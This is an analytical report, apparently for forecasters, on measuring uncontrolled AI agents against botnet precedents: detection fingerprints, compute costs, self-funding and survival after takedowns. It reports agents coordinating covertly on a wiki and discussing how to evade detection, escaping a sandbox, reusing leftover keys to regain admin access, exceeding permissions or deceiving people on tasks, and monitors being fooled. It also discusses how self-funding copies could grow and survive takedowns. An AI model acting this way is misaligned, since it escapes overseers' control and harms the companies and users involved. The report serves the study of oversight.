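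The investigators' lists overlapped on a core group of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners. This overlap can't support a capture-recapture estimate of how many sites remain undiscovered, because the lists weren't independent. Many investigators had searched for names and text from the same wiki.

A month later, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) stresses that Wikimedia discovered this itself rather than hearing about it from OpenAI. WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026) also describes the evidence as signs that Wikimedia's team had found. Even if the attribution is right, it identifies only a company, which can run many unrelated groups of agents.

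### How much a match proves

The investigators matched sites by identical strings of data, by similar usernames and by unusual questions. These are not equally good evidence. The strength of a match is how much more often it would occur on a site that the agents had used than on one they hadn't. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds after the match = odds before the match × strength

Suppose that agents from the German wiki used one in every 100 sites on a list of candidates, so the odds for any one site are 1 to 99. Investigators find a trait that the agents always left behind. The result depends almost entirely on how often the trait appears elsewhere:

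| How often the trait appears on unrelated sites | Strength | Chance that a matching site is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 3 | 3% |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99% |

A popular model's behavioural fingerprint could easily belong in the top row. A question about cancer in Iowa is rarer, but a student might ask it, or another company's agents might be taking a similar test. A long, meaningless string that appears on two sites at about the same time is much stronger evidence, because two unrelated visitors are very unlikely to produce the same one.

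Publicity weakens that evidence. The researchers released their data, and Willison turned it into a public, searchable database. A prankster could then copy a string to another wiki, and journalists and volunteers would copy it innocently. A trait that had appeared on one unrelated site in 10,000 might soon appear on one in 200, and the chance that a new match was genuine would fall from 99% to 67%. Matches that a site's records reliably date to before 4 September are unaffected.

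### How long a fingerprint lasts

Fingerprints from the wiki can therefore still help reconstruct what happened in May and June, as long as the evidence survives. The researchers rebuilt DSEwiki's deleted pages from its edit history, but other sites may not keep one. A commenter on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* urged people to search further and save the evidence before agents or site owners removed it.

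Fingerprints are much less reliable for finding the next group of agents. Slammer's signature never went out of date because Slammer could not change. The wiki agents reacted to the moderator's deletions while the clean-up was still under way, and some of their messages discussed how to avoid detection. They might have dropped their telltale names just as quickly if they had known outsiders were searching for them. New agents can also lack an old fingerprint simply because the developer has changed the model or the task.

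Agents with web access might read about the search. The researchers' website apparently blocked requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers. A commenter objected to keeping models from learning how people document AI misbehaviour. Blocking two companies' servers would do little to keep agents from finding out about the search once newspapers had covered it.

Researchers and journalists repeatedly exposed Secondary Infektion, a human-run online influence operation. *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered* suggests that exposure may have caused steep drops in its output in July 2019 and January 2020. But a fall in recognised output could mean either that the operators stopped or that they continued in a way nobody recognised. If a count of AI agents relied on publicised names, it would have the same ambiguity and would tend to fall after every successful investigation.

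### Tests of continuity

A better test for AI looks for something that the earlier system passed on to the later one and that an unrelated system would be unlikely to have. Four kinds of link seem most useful:

- Shared memory, meaning that the later instance uses private notes from the earlier one. Public notes are weaker evidence, because any agent could have read DSEwiki.
- Shared credentials, such as a password or key that the earlier instance created. A key from the open web proves little. DeGraff found that the wiki agents had used other people's exposed keys to collect FBI crime statistics, and anyone else could have found the same keys.
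- Shared funds, meaning that the same money pays for both. A payment company could confirm this, though one person may also pay for several unrelated agents.
- Coordination, meaning that instances divide up work or act on each other's requests. This can link instances that run at the same time even if they use different models.

Agents that had no contact with each other could have ended up on the same page, so a return to that page does not establish that the same system is back. Willison raises the possibility that training taught the model to use DSEwiki, in which case new agents could have gone there without any message from earlier ones. Commenters on the researchers' report thought it more likely that agents had searched for suitable wikis independently.

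Most of these links are visible only to companies that keep the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, describes what developers and deployers should keep for investigators, including the reasoning that agents write as they work. A forecasting question could require a developer, cloud company or payment firm to confirm at least one link, so that the system's own claims alone could not resolve the question.

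The tests suggest that the wiki agents and the Hugging Face attackers of summer 2026 were separate groups, although both came from OpenAI and built message boards. OpenAI says the two cases were unrelated. Nolan reports that outside researchers also believe the groups were separate, because OpenAI had given the wiki agents web access while the attackers had escaped a sandbox. No published evidence shows that the two groups shared private notes or worked together.

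Incident databases may not make this distinction. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, gave the wiki episode at least three entries within three days. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the episode to spring 2024, and another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates it to May 2023. A third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. A count of these entries would include the same episode three times, and a reader relying on the third would treat two groups of agents as one.

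Continuity also determines how long a system has lasted. The wiki agents worked in sessions with time limits, so no single instance needed to run for weeks. The group's lifetime depends on which edits belong to it:

| Edits included | First | Last | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSEwiki until the pause | 24 May | 22 June | 29 |
| The July edits as well | 24 May | 2 July | 39 |
| The July edits and the earlier test edits | 11 May | 2 July | 52 |

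Leaving aside whether OpenAI had lost control of these agents, a question with a 30-day threshold would resolve no on the first definition and yes on the other two. The first definition is the easiest to defend because agents passed answers from one batch to the next during those weeks, whereas the July edits were on a different topic and the early May test edits contained little that a later agent could have used. OpenAI's logs might show a connection that the public pages don't, which would change the answer to yes.

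## Small compute footprints and financial self-support

A system that lasts 52 days might occupy one machine or ten thousand. Researchers usually report the number of machines first for a botnet, because it is a fair guide to how much harm the operator can do. It is a much poorer guide for AI, because a few rented machines can run a capable agent, and the agent's ability to keep paying for them may matter more than how many it has.

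### Why size matters for botnets

The harm a botnet does grows roughly in line with its number of bots. The operator does the planning, so each new bot can add to the harm without any skill of its own. In a flood attack, where bots overwhelm a website with traffic, twice as many similar machines send about twice as much. A bot that sends spam adds an address that filters may not have blocked yet. Each computer infected with Torpig gave the operators another owner whose bank details they could steal. But one computer in a company's payments department may be worth more to a thief than a thousand home machines.

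Adding machines does less for an AI system. The system can run more instances at once, which helps when the work divides into parts or when many attempts raise the odds that one succeeds. The July attack on Hugging Face benefited from this because hundreds of agents shared what they found. But more machines don't make the model more capable, and a single instance of a strong model can do some tasks that weaker models can't do in any number.

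Host counts can also make a system look far larger than it is. Anthropic estimates that Kimwolf's roughly two million devices had only about as much compute as 40 H100s. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.95 an hour for one H100 on 28 November, so renting 40 would cost $118 an hour. They would fit in five eight-GPU servers, which would count as five hosts, compared with about two million for the botnet.

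### What a capable agent runs on

The size of a model sets the minimum hardware. Its weights consist of numbers called parameters, and normally all of them must fit in the memory of the GPUs that run the model:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually release models at two bytes per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and put the rent at $1 to $2 an hour in May 2026. Their larger model, with 122 billion parameters, took up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. It needed two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair.

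Those prices were still roughly right at the end of the year, though they vary by seller. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 with a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. The cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Two H100s therefore cost between about $5.50 and $9 an hour. A100s became harder to get. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that customers were renting 90% of the A100s it tracked in September 2026, up from 74% in March, and that the price had risen by 20%.

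A system could pay much less by running a compressed model, with some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, small enough for a gaming card. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)*, a price list on a site that earns commissions from its links, showed 24-gigabyte cards for 16 to 27 cents an hour. Many of the cheapest offers come from small hosts, whose machines may be less reliable than a large cloud company's.

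Much less is known about how much hardware the best models need, because their developers don't publish the models' sizes. Air and colleagues say only that running the most capable models may take specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes, and some open-weight models are already about that size. Thirteen H100s could hold the weights, but these GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so the system would probably rent sixteen.

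| Model | Memory for weights | Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, compressed | 14 GB | One 24 GB card | $0.16–0.27 | $117–197 |
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | One A100 | $1–2 | $730–1,460 |
| 122 billion parameters | 119 GB | Two H100s | $5–8 | $3,650–5,840 |
| One trillion parameters (illustration) | 1,000 GB | Sixteen H100s | $47 | $34,500 |

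The last bill is high for a system funded by odd jobs, but not for a company or a successful criminal group. A frontier system could also avoid it by handing its work to a smaller model, or by training one to imitate it. Air and colleagues expect such methods to lower the threshold.

These are costs per machine, and one machine can serve many instances. Ornn estimates that an A100 under ordinary load can run a 120-billion-parameter open model for about $0.29 per million output tokens. The model is cheap to run because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would cost about five cents an hour, not counting the text it reads. One rented GPU could therefore support dozens of slow-working agents.

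### Weighting compute by capability

One possible replacement for a host count is capability-weighted compute, which multiplies the hardware a system runs by the ability of its model. If hardware is measured in H100 equivalents and ability by the success rate on a fixed test, then:

score = H100 equivalents × success rate

The score for a system with several models would be the sum of the scores for each model. This measure corrects the worst error in the Kimwolf comparison, because two million TV boxes would count as 40 H100s. If the boxes ran a model that always failed the test, their score would be zero.

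However, Palisade's replication results show a problem with this score. On the first target, the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 19% of the attempts it didn't refuse. It ran on two H100s, so its score is 2 × 0.19, or 0.38. The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded 33% of the time on one A100, which does about a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so its score is 1/3 × 0.33, or 0.11. The larger system scores more than three times as high, although the smaller one succeeded more often and costs about a quarter as much to rent.

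Multiplying the two numbers treats hardware as a substitute for ability, which it sometimes is. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts have a 46% chance of at least one success. But if a task is beyond the model, more copies won't help, and a success rate measured on an easier test wouldn't show this.

The choice of test may matter more than the formula. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, so it would get the maximum weight on that test. In a test of running businesses the same week, it made no sales. Forecasters would therefore give the same model opposite weights depending on whether they were interested in sabotage or financial independence.

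The score also requires someone to know which model the system is running, and it doesn't account for what the system can access. An agent with administrator passwords inside an AI company could do more damage on one GPU than an outsider with a hundred. Reporting ability and hardware separately would be more useful. A forecasting question could then set a minimum level of ability and require only enough computing power to run one instance.

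### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can see a customer's name, hardware, traffic and payment method, and can usually measure how hard the GPUs are working. Companies don't ordinarily inspect what customers store or compute, partly for legal reasons and partly because many customers would leave if they did. So a GPU that is busy all month and exchanges modest amounts of text with the internet could be running a small firm's chatbot, a student's project or an uncontrolled AI system.

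Automatic screening for such a rare event would probably produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 50,000 customers who each rent a single GPU, and one of them is an uncontrolled AI. If the screening wrongly flags 1% of ordinary customers, staff will have to investigate about 500 innocent accounts to find at most one real case.

Identity checks tend to get stricter as purchases grow. For a small on-demand account, a provider may require only an email address, a phone number and a working payment method, though it may limit how much a new customer can rent. A long contract for many GPUs is more likely to require a registered company and a credit check. Banks have to verify the person or company behind an account, and an AI system is not a person or a company. Someone renting one A100 may face fewer checks than someone renting a thousand, even if both could run a dangerous agent.

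An account that passes these checks may not have a person in charge. Somebody could open it and then leave an agent to run it, or an agent could use someone else's identity. In either case, the provider's records would show a human customer.

Renting a machine also removes the usual complainant. The owner of a hacked server didn't agree to the program's use of it, loses computing power and has a reason to call the police, whereas a provider that rents out a server has agreed to the deal and makes money from it. If the program runs a public model, nobody has stolen the weights either. The rental may break the provider's terms of service, but the provider has no particular reason to check until a payment fails or someone complains about what the machine is doing. An uncontrolled system that paid its bills and did legitimate work would not prompt a check in either way.

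### The self-support ratio

Financial self-support is the share of its running costs that a system meets from its own earnings, without a human patron:

self-support ratio = net earnings / running costs

Net earnings are the system's income minus the costs of the work itself, such as advertising or inventory. Running costs are the costs of keeping the AI operating. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's costs into running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. It defines an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers those costs over a chosen period, which corresponds to a ratio of net earnings to running costs of 1 or more.

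Starting capital, gifts and investments don't count as earnings, because they come from patrons. Stolen money counts, since it can also cover the system's running costs, but it should be recorded separately because victims may report the theft.

Botnets have no equivalent of financial self-support, because their operators take the profit and the owners of the infected machines pay for the electricity and hardware. A bot will therefore keep running if its operator's bank account is frozen, whereas an AI system that rents its server will lose it once its money runs out. An AI system on hacked machines has running costs close to zero, so the ratio of its income to those costs has no useful meaning.

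A ratio above 1 doesn't show loss of control, because an AI can run an online shop at a profit while its owner remains able to close it at any time. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which several agents pay into a wallet they share with their developer, who could stop them by withdrawing the money. Even an agent with its own money may depend on one host or on an account that requires a verified identity. Whoever controls that host or account can stop the agent regardless of its balance.

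A system also does not need a high ratio to last for some time. With $1,000 in savings and no income, it could rent an A100 for three to six weeks, which could be enough to meet a 30-day threshold.

### From surplus to growth

Suppose one instance occupies an A100 at $2 an hour, or $1,460 a month, and has net earnings of $2,000. Its ratio is 1.37 and its monthly surplus is $540. To pay for a second machine for a month, it must save for 1,460 / 540, or 2.7 months. If s is the ratio, the general formula is:

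months of saving = 1 / (s − 1)

| Self-support ratio | Time to save a month's costs for a second machine |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never |
| 1.1 | 10 months |
| 1.37 | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 1 month |
| 5 | About 8 days |

If every machine earned as much as the first and saved separately to fund its own copy, the number of machines would double every 2.7 months and reach about 1,000 after 27 months. If the system instead copied itself to hacked servers at roughly the pace of Palisade's tests, and every attempt succeeded, it could reach 1,000 machines in ten hours.

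The estimate of months depends on how much rent a new instance needs in reserve. Cloud companies often charge by the hour, so an instance that started earning at once might need only a day's rent, which the first instance could save in 2.7 days. Growth would then depend on finding customers. A new business seldom earns money on its first day, so a month's rent is a more realistic reserve. Demand would also limit growth, since the thousandth instance would compete with the other 999 for the same work.

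Small margins make growth fragile. Suppose a system has an income-to-cost ratio of 1.1 and its only cost is renting H100s. Nebius' October price rise of about 17% would reduce the ratio to 0.94, and the system would start to use up its savings.

### Tests of buying computing power

AISI tested some of the necessary skills in 2025 with RepliBench, which has 20 families of tasks. In one, an agent has to sign up for a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to produce a false identity document and a matching photograph for a simple identity check.

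AISI tested seven leading models. They were good at using cloud companies' websites, choosing servers of a suitable size and making cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. All seven failed the identity check, but AISI expected better image generators to help models pass it soon.

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but AISI counted a task as a success if any one of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds in only 6.7% of independent attempts has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. That may be good enough for choosing a server, where a failed attempt does little harm. It is less likely to be good enough for passing an identity check, since a provider may close the account after one bad document.

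RepliBench is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are several generations old. It also tested each skill separately, so an agent could rent a server with money from AISI without showing that it could earn that money itself.

### Businesses run by AI

Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of freelance projects such as architectural design, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work. They also describe an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that pace it would make roughly $870 a month, which would pay for renting an A100 GPU continuously at $1 an hour but would cover only 60% of the bill at $2. One good week is also weak evidence of a steady income.

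Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI models in charge of real businesses, ran the most direct test of earning ability. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 in capital per business and no human help. The models had to devise a product that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot, and they weren't allowed to contact strangers to sell it.

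All 15 businesses lost money. The individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and losses of $2,742:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The ranking by profit is misleading because Astra came first by spending the least, including only $65 per business on advertising. All three models lost money, so a model that did nothing for 77 hours would have ranked above them. Ten of the 15 businesses made no sales, so their net earnings were negative and their self-support ratios were below zero, whatever the models cost to run.

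Seventy-seven hours is a short time to judge a new company, and many human founders would also have lost money by then. Andon Labs' rules also excluded some ordinary ways of finding customers. But the test was easier in other ways, because each business started with a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and web hosting. No model had to pass the identity checks that models had failed in RepliBench. Faisal reports that Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service. Such refusals would seriously hinder a system that had to open its own accounts.

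The result shows that these models couldn't quickly build an honest business from nothing. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system willing to commit crimes could support itself. The same Astra model compromised AISI's hardened network at a median cost of $168. A theft of $50,000 would pay for an A100 at $2 an hour for almost three years. But theft, unlike honest work, would leave a victim with a reason to investigate.

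### Novelty and promotion

Andon Labs has also run longer experiments, which received contradictory press coverage. In April 2026 it put a Gemini agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. On 12 May, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported $5,700 in sales and more than $16,000 spent from a $21,000 budget. Three days later, PYMNTS published an article titled *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

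The café could have had strong sales and still lost money, especially since some of its spending was on setup. But it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee attributed these purchases to the model's limited memory of its earlier orders.

Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café's early sales didn't last, and that by November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model alone cost at least as much as the café's total revenue. The café had used more than three quarters of its budget by May and was still unprofitable six months later, so Andon Labs has probably put in more money.

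Even a profitable café would have been only partly Mona's achievement. Andon Labs signed the lease, and people made and served the food. Some customers may also have come because an AI was in charge, and a hidden system couldn't attract customers that way without revealing itself.

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco raises the same issue. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes it as a store with no clear purpose except to market the startup. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that by September a visitor had found no customers and fast-growing losses. Publicity can also attract people who want to exploit an AI. Slashdot describes an earlier vending machine that went bankrupt after reporters talked its AI into giving away all its stock.

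The startup benefits from attention because it is promoting a platform for autonomous companies. That is a good reason to doubt claims that its agents run a business alone, but a weaker reason to doubt the losses, which make the platform look bad. Judging whether an AI business is independent would require knowing who supplied the money, who signed the contracts, and whether anyone covered its losses.

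### Agents with cryptocurrency wallets

An agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank. Anyone can create a wallet without proving their identity, and whoever has its secret key can spend what is in it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that an agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on computing power becomes genuinely autonomous.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects that conclusion. A wallet lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one, which the survey calls automation, but it doesn't make the agent harder to shut down, since an operator can still turn off the server or the model. The survey also notes that agents already use ordinary financial services through software. The survey is right, at least about agents on someone else's server. A wallet could matter more to a self-hosted copy with no operator, because it removes one point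 at which a bank might check the customer's identity.

Few of the agents with wallets seem to be independent. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined ten prominent projects that present themselves as AI investment agents and found that only three actively traded pooled funds. The rest mostly gave advice, ran simulations or put money into passive investments. Developers of one popular agent framework told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

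The money in these wallets came largely from people. Many projects sold the public a token, a tradable digital coin whose price depends mainly on enthusiasm for the project. Yu and colleagues studied the funds of 11 agents and found that they still had more than $30 million in paper gains, while their 925,323 token holders had lost a combined $191.7 million. The top 1% of wallets took 81.4% of all gains. The tokens had fallen an average of 93% from their peaks. Most of the apparent income was therefore money moving from late buyers to early ones.

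An agent with enough money in its wallet can run for years without earning anything. One of the best-known agents, ai16z, held $138,957 in November 2025, enough to rent an A100 at $2 an hour for almost eight years even if its self-support ratio were zero the whole time. A forecaster would have to check whether a wallet's balance came from sales, trading profits or token buyers before treating it as a sign of self-support.

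Public blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, make part of that check easy because anyone can look up the amount and time of a payment, but they don't show who decided to make it. Four of the ten projects used public addresses, yet Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether an agent had made the trades itself or a person had signed them. To find out, they would need records from the machine that held the signing key, and those records usually belong to the project's operators or their cloud company.

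## Persistence after a takedown

Persistence after a takedown is how well malware or an AI agent survives an attempt to shut it down. Malware researchers measure it by counting the infections that remain at intervals after the attempt. It is separate from how long an agent can run without interference, which can be years if the agent has enough money to pay for its servers.

### Survival curves and half-lives

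A survival curve shows what fraction of a group is still active at each moment after a starting point, in this case the takedown. If owners clean a constant share of the remaining machines each week, the curve is exponential:

S(t) = e^(−γt)

Here S(t) is the fraction of infections left after t weeks, and γ is the weekly rate of loss. The half-life, the time it takes for half the infections to disappear, is ln 2 / γ, or about 0.69 / γ weeks. A botnet of a million machines with a half-life of one year would have 500,000 left after one year, 250,000 after two and 125,000 after three. It would take about ten years to fall below 1,000.

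Like a spread rate, a half-life can be accurate even if every count is too low, as long as each count misses the same share of machines. But a true survival curve follows the same machines throughout, and botnet counts often don't. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked Hajime and Mozi, two botnets of internet-connected devices, for eight months. Their sizes stayed stable because roughly as many devices appeared as disappeared each day. The researchers thought that new infections were probably replacing cleaned devices, and that some devices were probably being counted as new after restarting.

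Suppose a botnet of 100,000 devices loses 2% of them each day and infects 2,000 new ones. Its size never changes, but after eight months fewer than 1% of the original devices are still infected. The botnet has persisted, although a typical infection lasted only about five weeks.

### Conficker's long decline

The best long-term record comes from Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected machine tried 250 new web addresses a day, and the worm's operators needed to register only one of them to send orders. In early 2009 an industry coalition, the Conficker Working Group, set out to register or block all of the addresses each day. It failed to do so twice in March, and the operators used those lapses to update some of the infected machines to a new version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. In April they installed a fake antivirus program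 on those machines, and they later abandoned the botnet.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the sinkhole logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014, using hourly averages so that changing IP addresses would not distort the trend. Conficker kept growing for nearly two years after the coalition intervened, because the worm carried its own instructions for spreading. It peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, when it had run out of vulnerable machines, and then declined exponentially.

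The median rate of loss was 0.009 a week, or 37% a year, which gives a half-life of about 77 weeks. The botnet shrank by 23% a year in the slowest countries, a half-life of 2.7 years, and by more than 50% a year in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. The Working Group had reported more than five million in January 2011, which implies a fall of about 36% a year between the two counts, very close to the median.

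Several countries had set up national clean-up centres to help internet providers warn infected customers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster there. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the market share of the Windows versions Conficker infected, so people with infected computers seem to have been less likely than others to replace them. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

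If the number of infected machines had started at a million in September 2014 and fallen at the median rate, about 4,000 would have been left by July 2026, or about 46,000 at the slowest countries' rate. These are projections, and they cover only machines that can reach a sinkhole. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) reports that Conficker is still spreading in industrial networks, where it can arrive on a USB drive without any internet connection. The security company Dragos, where Carhart and Hoff work, is getting more requests for help with such infections. Companies are installing detection tools for the first time and finding infections that have been there for years, so the increase in requests doesn't mean Conficker is growing again.

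### Orphans, operators and dormant copies

By 2014 the surviving Conficker infections were orphaned, meaning the machines still contacted their command addresses but only defenders answered. "Persistence" can also mean that an operator keeps control through a takedown, that people rebuild an operation after losing it, or that a dormant copy survives and can start again.

Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware, is the standard example of an operation rebuilt after a takedown. In January 2021 police in several countries seized its command servers, and in April they used the botnet's own update system to remove the program from infected machines. New Emotet infections appeared in November 2021, delivered through machines already in another botnet, TrickBot. A survival curve for the original infections would have been close to zero by May, yet the operation resumed about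 ten months after police seized the servers.

Measuring control by the number of infected machines would wrongly rank Emotet as better controlled than Conficker. Emotet's operation returned after losing nearly all its machines, whereas Conficker remained on most of its machines but no longer had its operators.

Lumma, a password-stealing program that its developers rent to other criminals, is harder to classify. Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized much of its infrastructure in May 2025. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, concluded that Lumma "proved resilient" over the year, although a rival called Vidar did better. This supports the claim that the business survived, but it doesn't provide a half-life, and it covers all of 2025, including the months before the takedown. Counting infected machines would not help much either, because a password stealer can finish its work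 within minutes, so staying on the machine adds little.

Operators rebuild often enough that a fall in activity right after a takedown is weak evidence of success. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites an earlier study in which most takedowns had very little effect after six weeks, and warns that operators who escape prosecution may return with a more resilient system. A takedown can also damage the tools that would detect a return. In June 2013, Microsoft and the FBI redirected 1,400 botnets built with the Citadel malware to sinkholes. According to *On the Reverse Engineering of the Citadel Botnet* (2014), the operation disrupted decoy machines that researchers were using to locate the malware's creators, and criminals could still infect new machines and use other servers.

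Dormant copies are a common problem in factories. A contractor may plug in a USB drive last used months ago, or a maintenance laptop may bring Conficker back to a network that engineers have just cleaned. Carhart and Hoff list such devices among the main reasons that clean-ups fail and have to be repeated. An infected drive produces no network traffic while it sits in a drawer, so sensors cannot count it.

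### What would end an AI system

The effect of a takedown on an AI system depends on where its weights are. Suppose agents using a developer's hosted model have put their harness on 100 hacked machines. If the developer deletes their accounts, the agents stop at once, because every step needs a reply from the model. The harnesses may keep sending requests for years, and someone counting those requests would still find 100 infected machines. Conficker's orphans could still spread, but a harness can't choose its next step without a model. Unless the harnesses could switch to another model, the machines counted would be left over from a system that had already ended.

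Deleting accounts at the developer has no effect on a self-hosted copy of an AI system. The copy stops running when someone seizes or switches off its machines, or when its bills go unpaid. If it rents all its servers through one account, it would lose them all on the day the provider closes that account, so its survival curve would stay flat and then drop to zero. Conficker's curve, by contrast, declined smoothly because the infected machines had many owners acting separately.

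A half-life can still be used for a single system, as a way to express its probability of surviving. If systems of a certain kind have a half-life of ten days, each has a 12.5% chance of lasting 30 days. With a half-life of one year, the chance is 94%. Estimating the half-life would require a fair number of past cases, and there are none for self-hosted copies.

The fraction of copies that survive a takedown is the wrong measure if one survivor can rebuild the rest. Removing 90% of a botnet greatly reduces the harm it can do. But if an AI system has ten copies, and a takedown has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves a 65% chance that at least one copy escapes. This chance would be lower if the copies shared an account or a provider, since finding one would help to find the others.

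A stored copy gives off no signal, so observers would see zero running instances whether its owner had destroyed the file or saved it for later. Something has to start the copy, such as a person, a scheduled program or another agent, and once running it uses hardware that someone might notice. If the system used a public model, anyone can download the weights again, so the parts worth looking for are its private notes, keys and money.

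### Neglect and evasion

Conficker lasted because nobody dealt with the infected machines. Its operators had gone, its code no longer changed, and the patch had existed since before the outbreak. Carhart and Hoff explain why neglect can be rational in industry. A control system may have to stay in service for decades, the vendor may forbid changes to it, and a careless clean-up can do more damage than the worm. WannaCry, a worm from 2017, stops spreading if it can reach a particular web address, which a researcher registered during the outbreak. It survives in some isolated networks because machines there can't reach that address without an internet connection.

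An AI system might last for the same reasons. Someone could forget about an agent whose server is charged automatically to a company card. But a capable system might also last because it moves when a provider closes its account, or gets back in after its owners remove it. Two systems could both be running 90 days after a takedown, one on an overlooked server that an administrator could shut down in a minute, and the other after losing its servers three times and finding new ones each time. The number of attempts to stop it that a system has survived is more informative than the number of days, which doesn't distinguish these cases.

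Something close to re-entry happened during the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. After agents took control of the company's internal package store, staff replaced it, and the new one came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that afternoon. The first successful attempt came at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the replacement. The agents that got through were in newly launched runs, and the old message board was gone. However, OpenAI had trained its internal research model during the weeks when agents could use that board and reach the internet, so replacing the server removed the tools the agents had built but not what the model had learned.

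Access can also persist after the agents that obtained it have stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. No agent had needed to keep running in the meantime. A survival curve for instances would not have shown this persistence, because the later agents were new.

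Neglect can also keep a system running after a takedown. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every workload using the internal model's family was shut down and its weights locked away. On 29 July they found and stopped one more version, which was receiving little traffic. OpenAI gives no indication that this version had hidden or done anything wrong, so staff had probably overlooked it. The record of the shutdown was incomplete for six days, and a forecasting question that relied on the company's first statement could have resolved incorrectly.

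### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had looked at whether unauthorised agents could survive inside an AI company. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026 and covering February and March, examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report used the term "rogue deployment" for agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

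For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR combined that with six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and records of past misbehaviour. METR researcher David Rein also worked inside Anthropic, where he played a misaligned model trying to get past the company's monitoring. The exercise lasted three weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

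METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The evidence for a motive came mostly from cheating. Agents facing very hard tasks regularly deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it, and extra computing power would help with that. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. As for ability, Rein disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But he planned in private, and the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his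 notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

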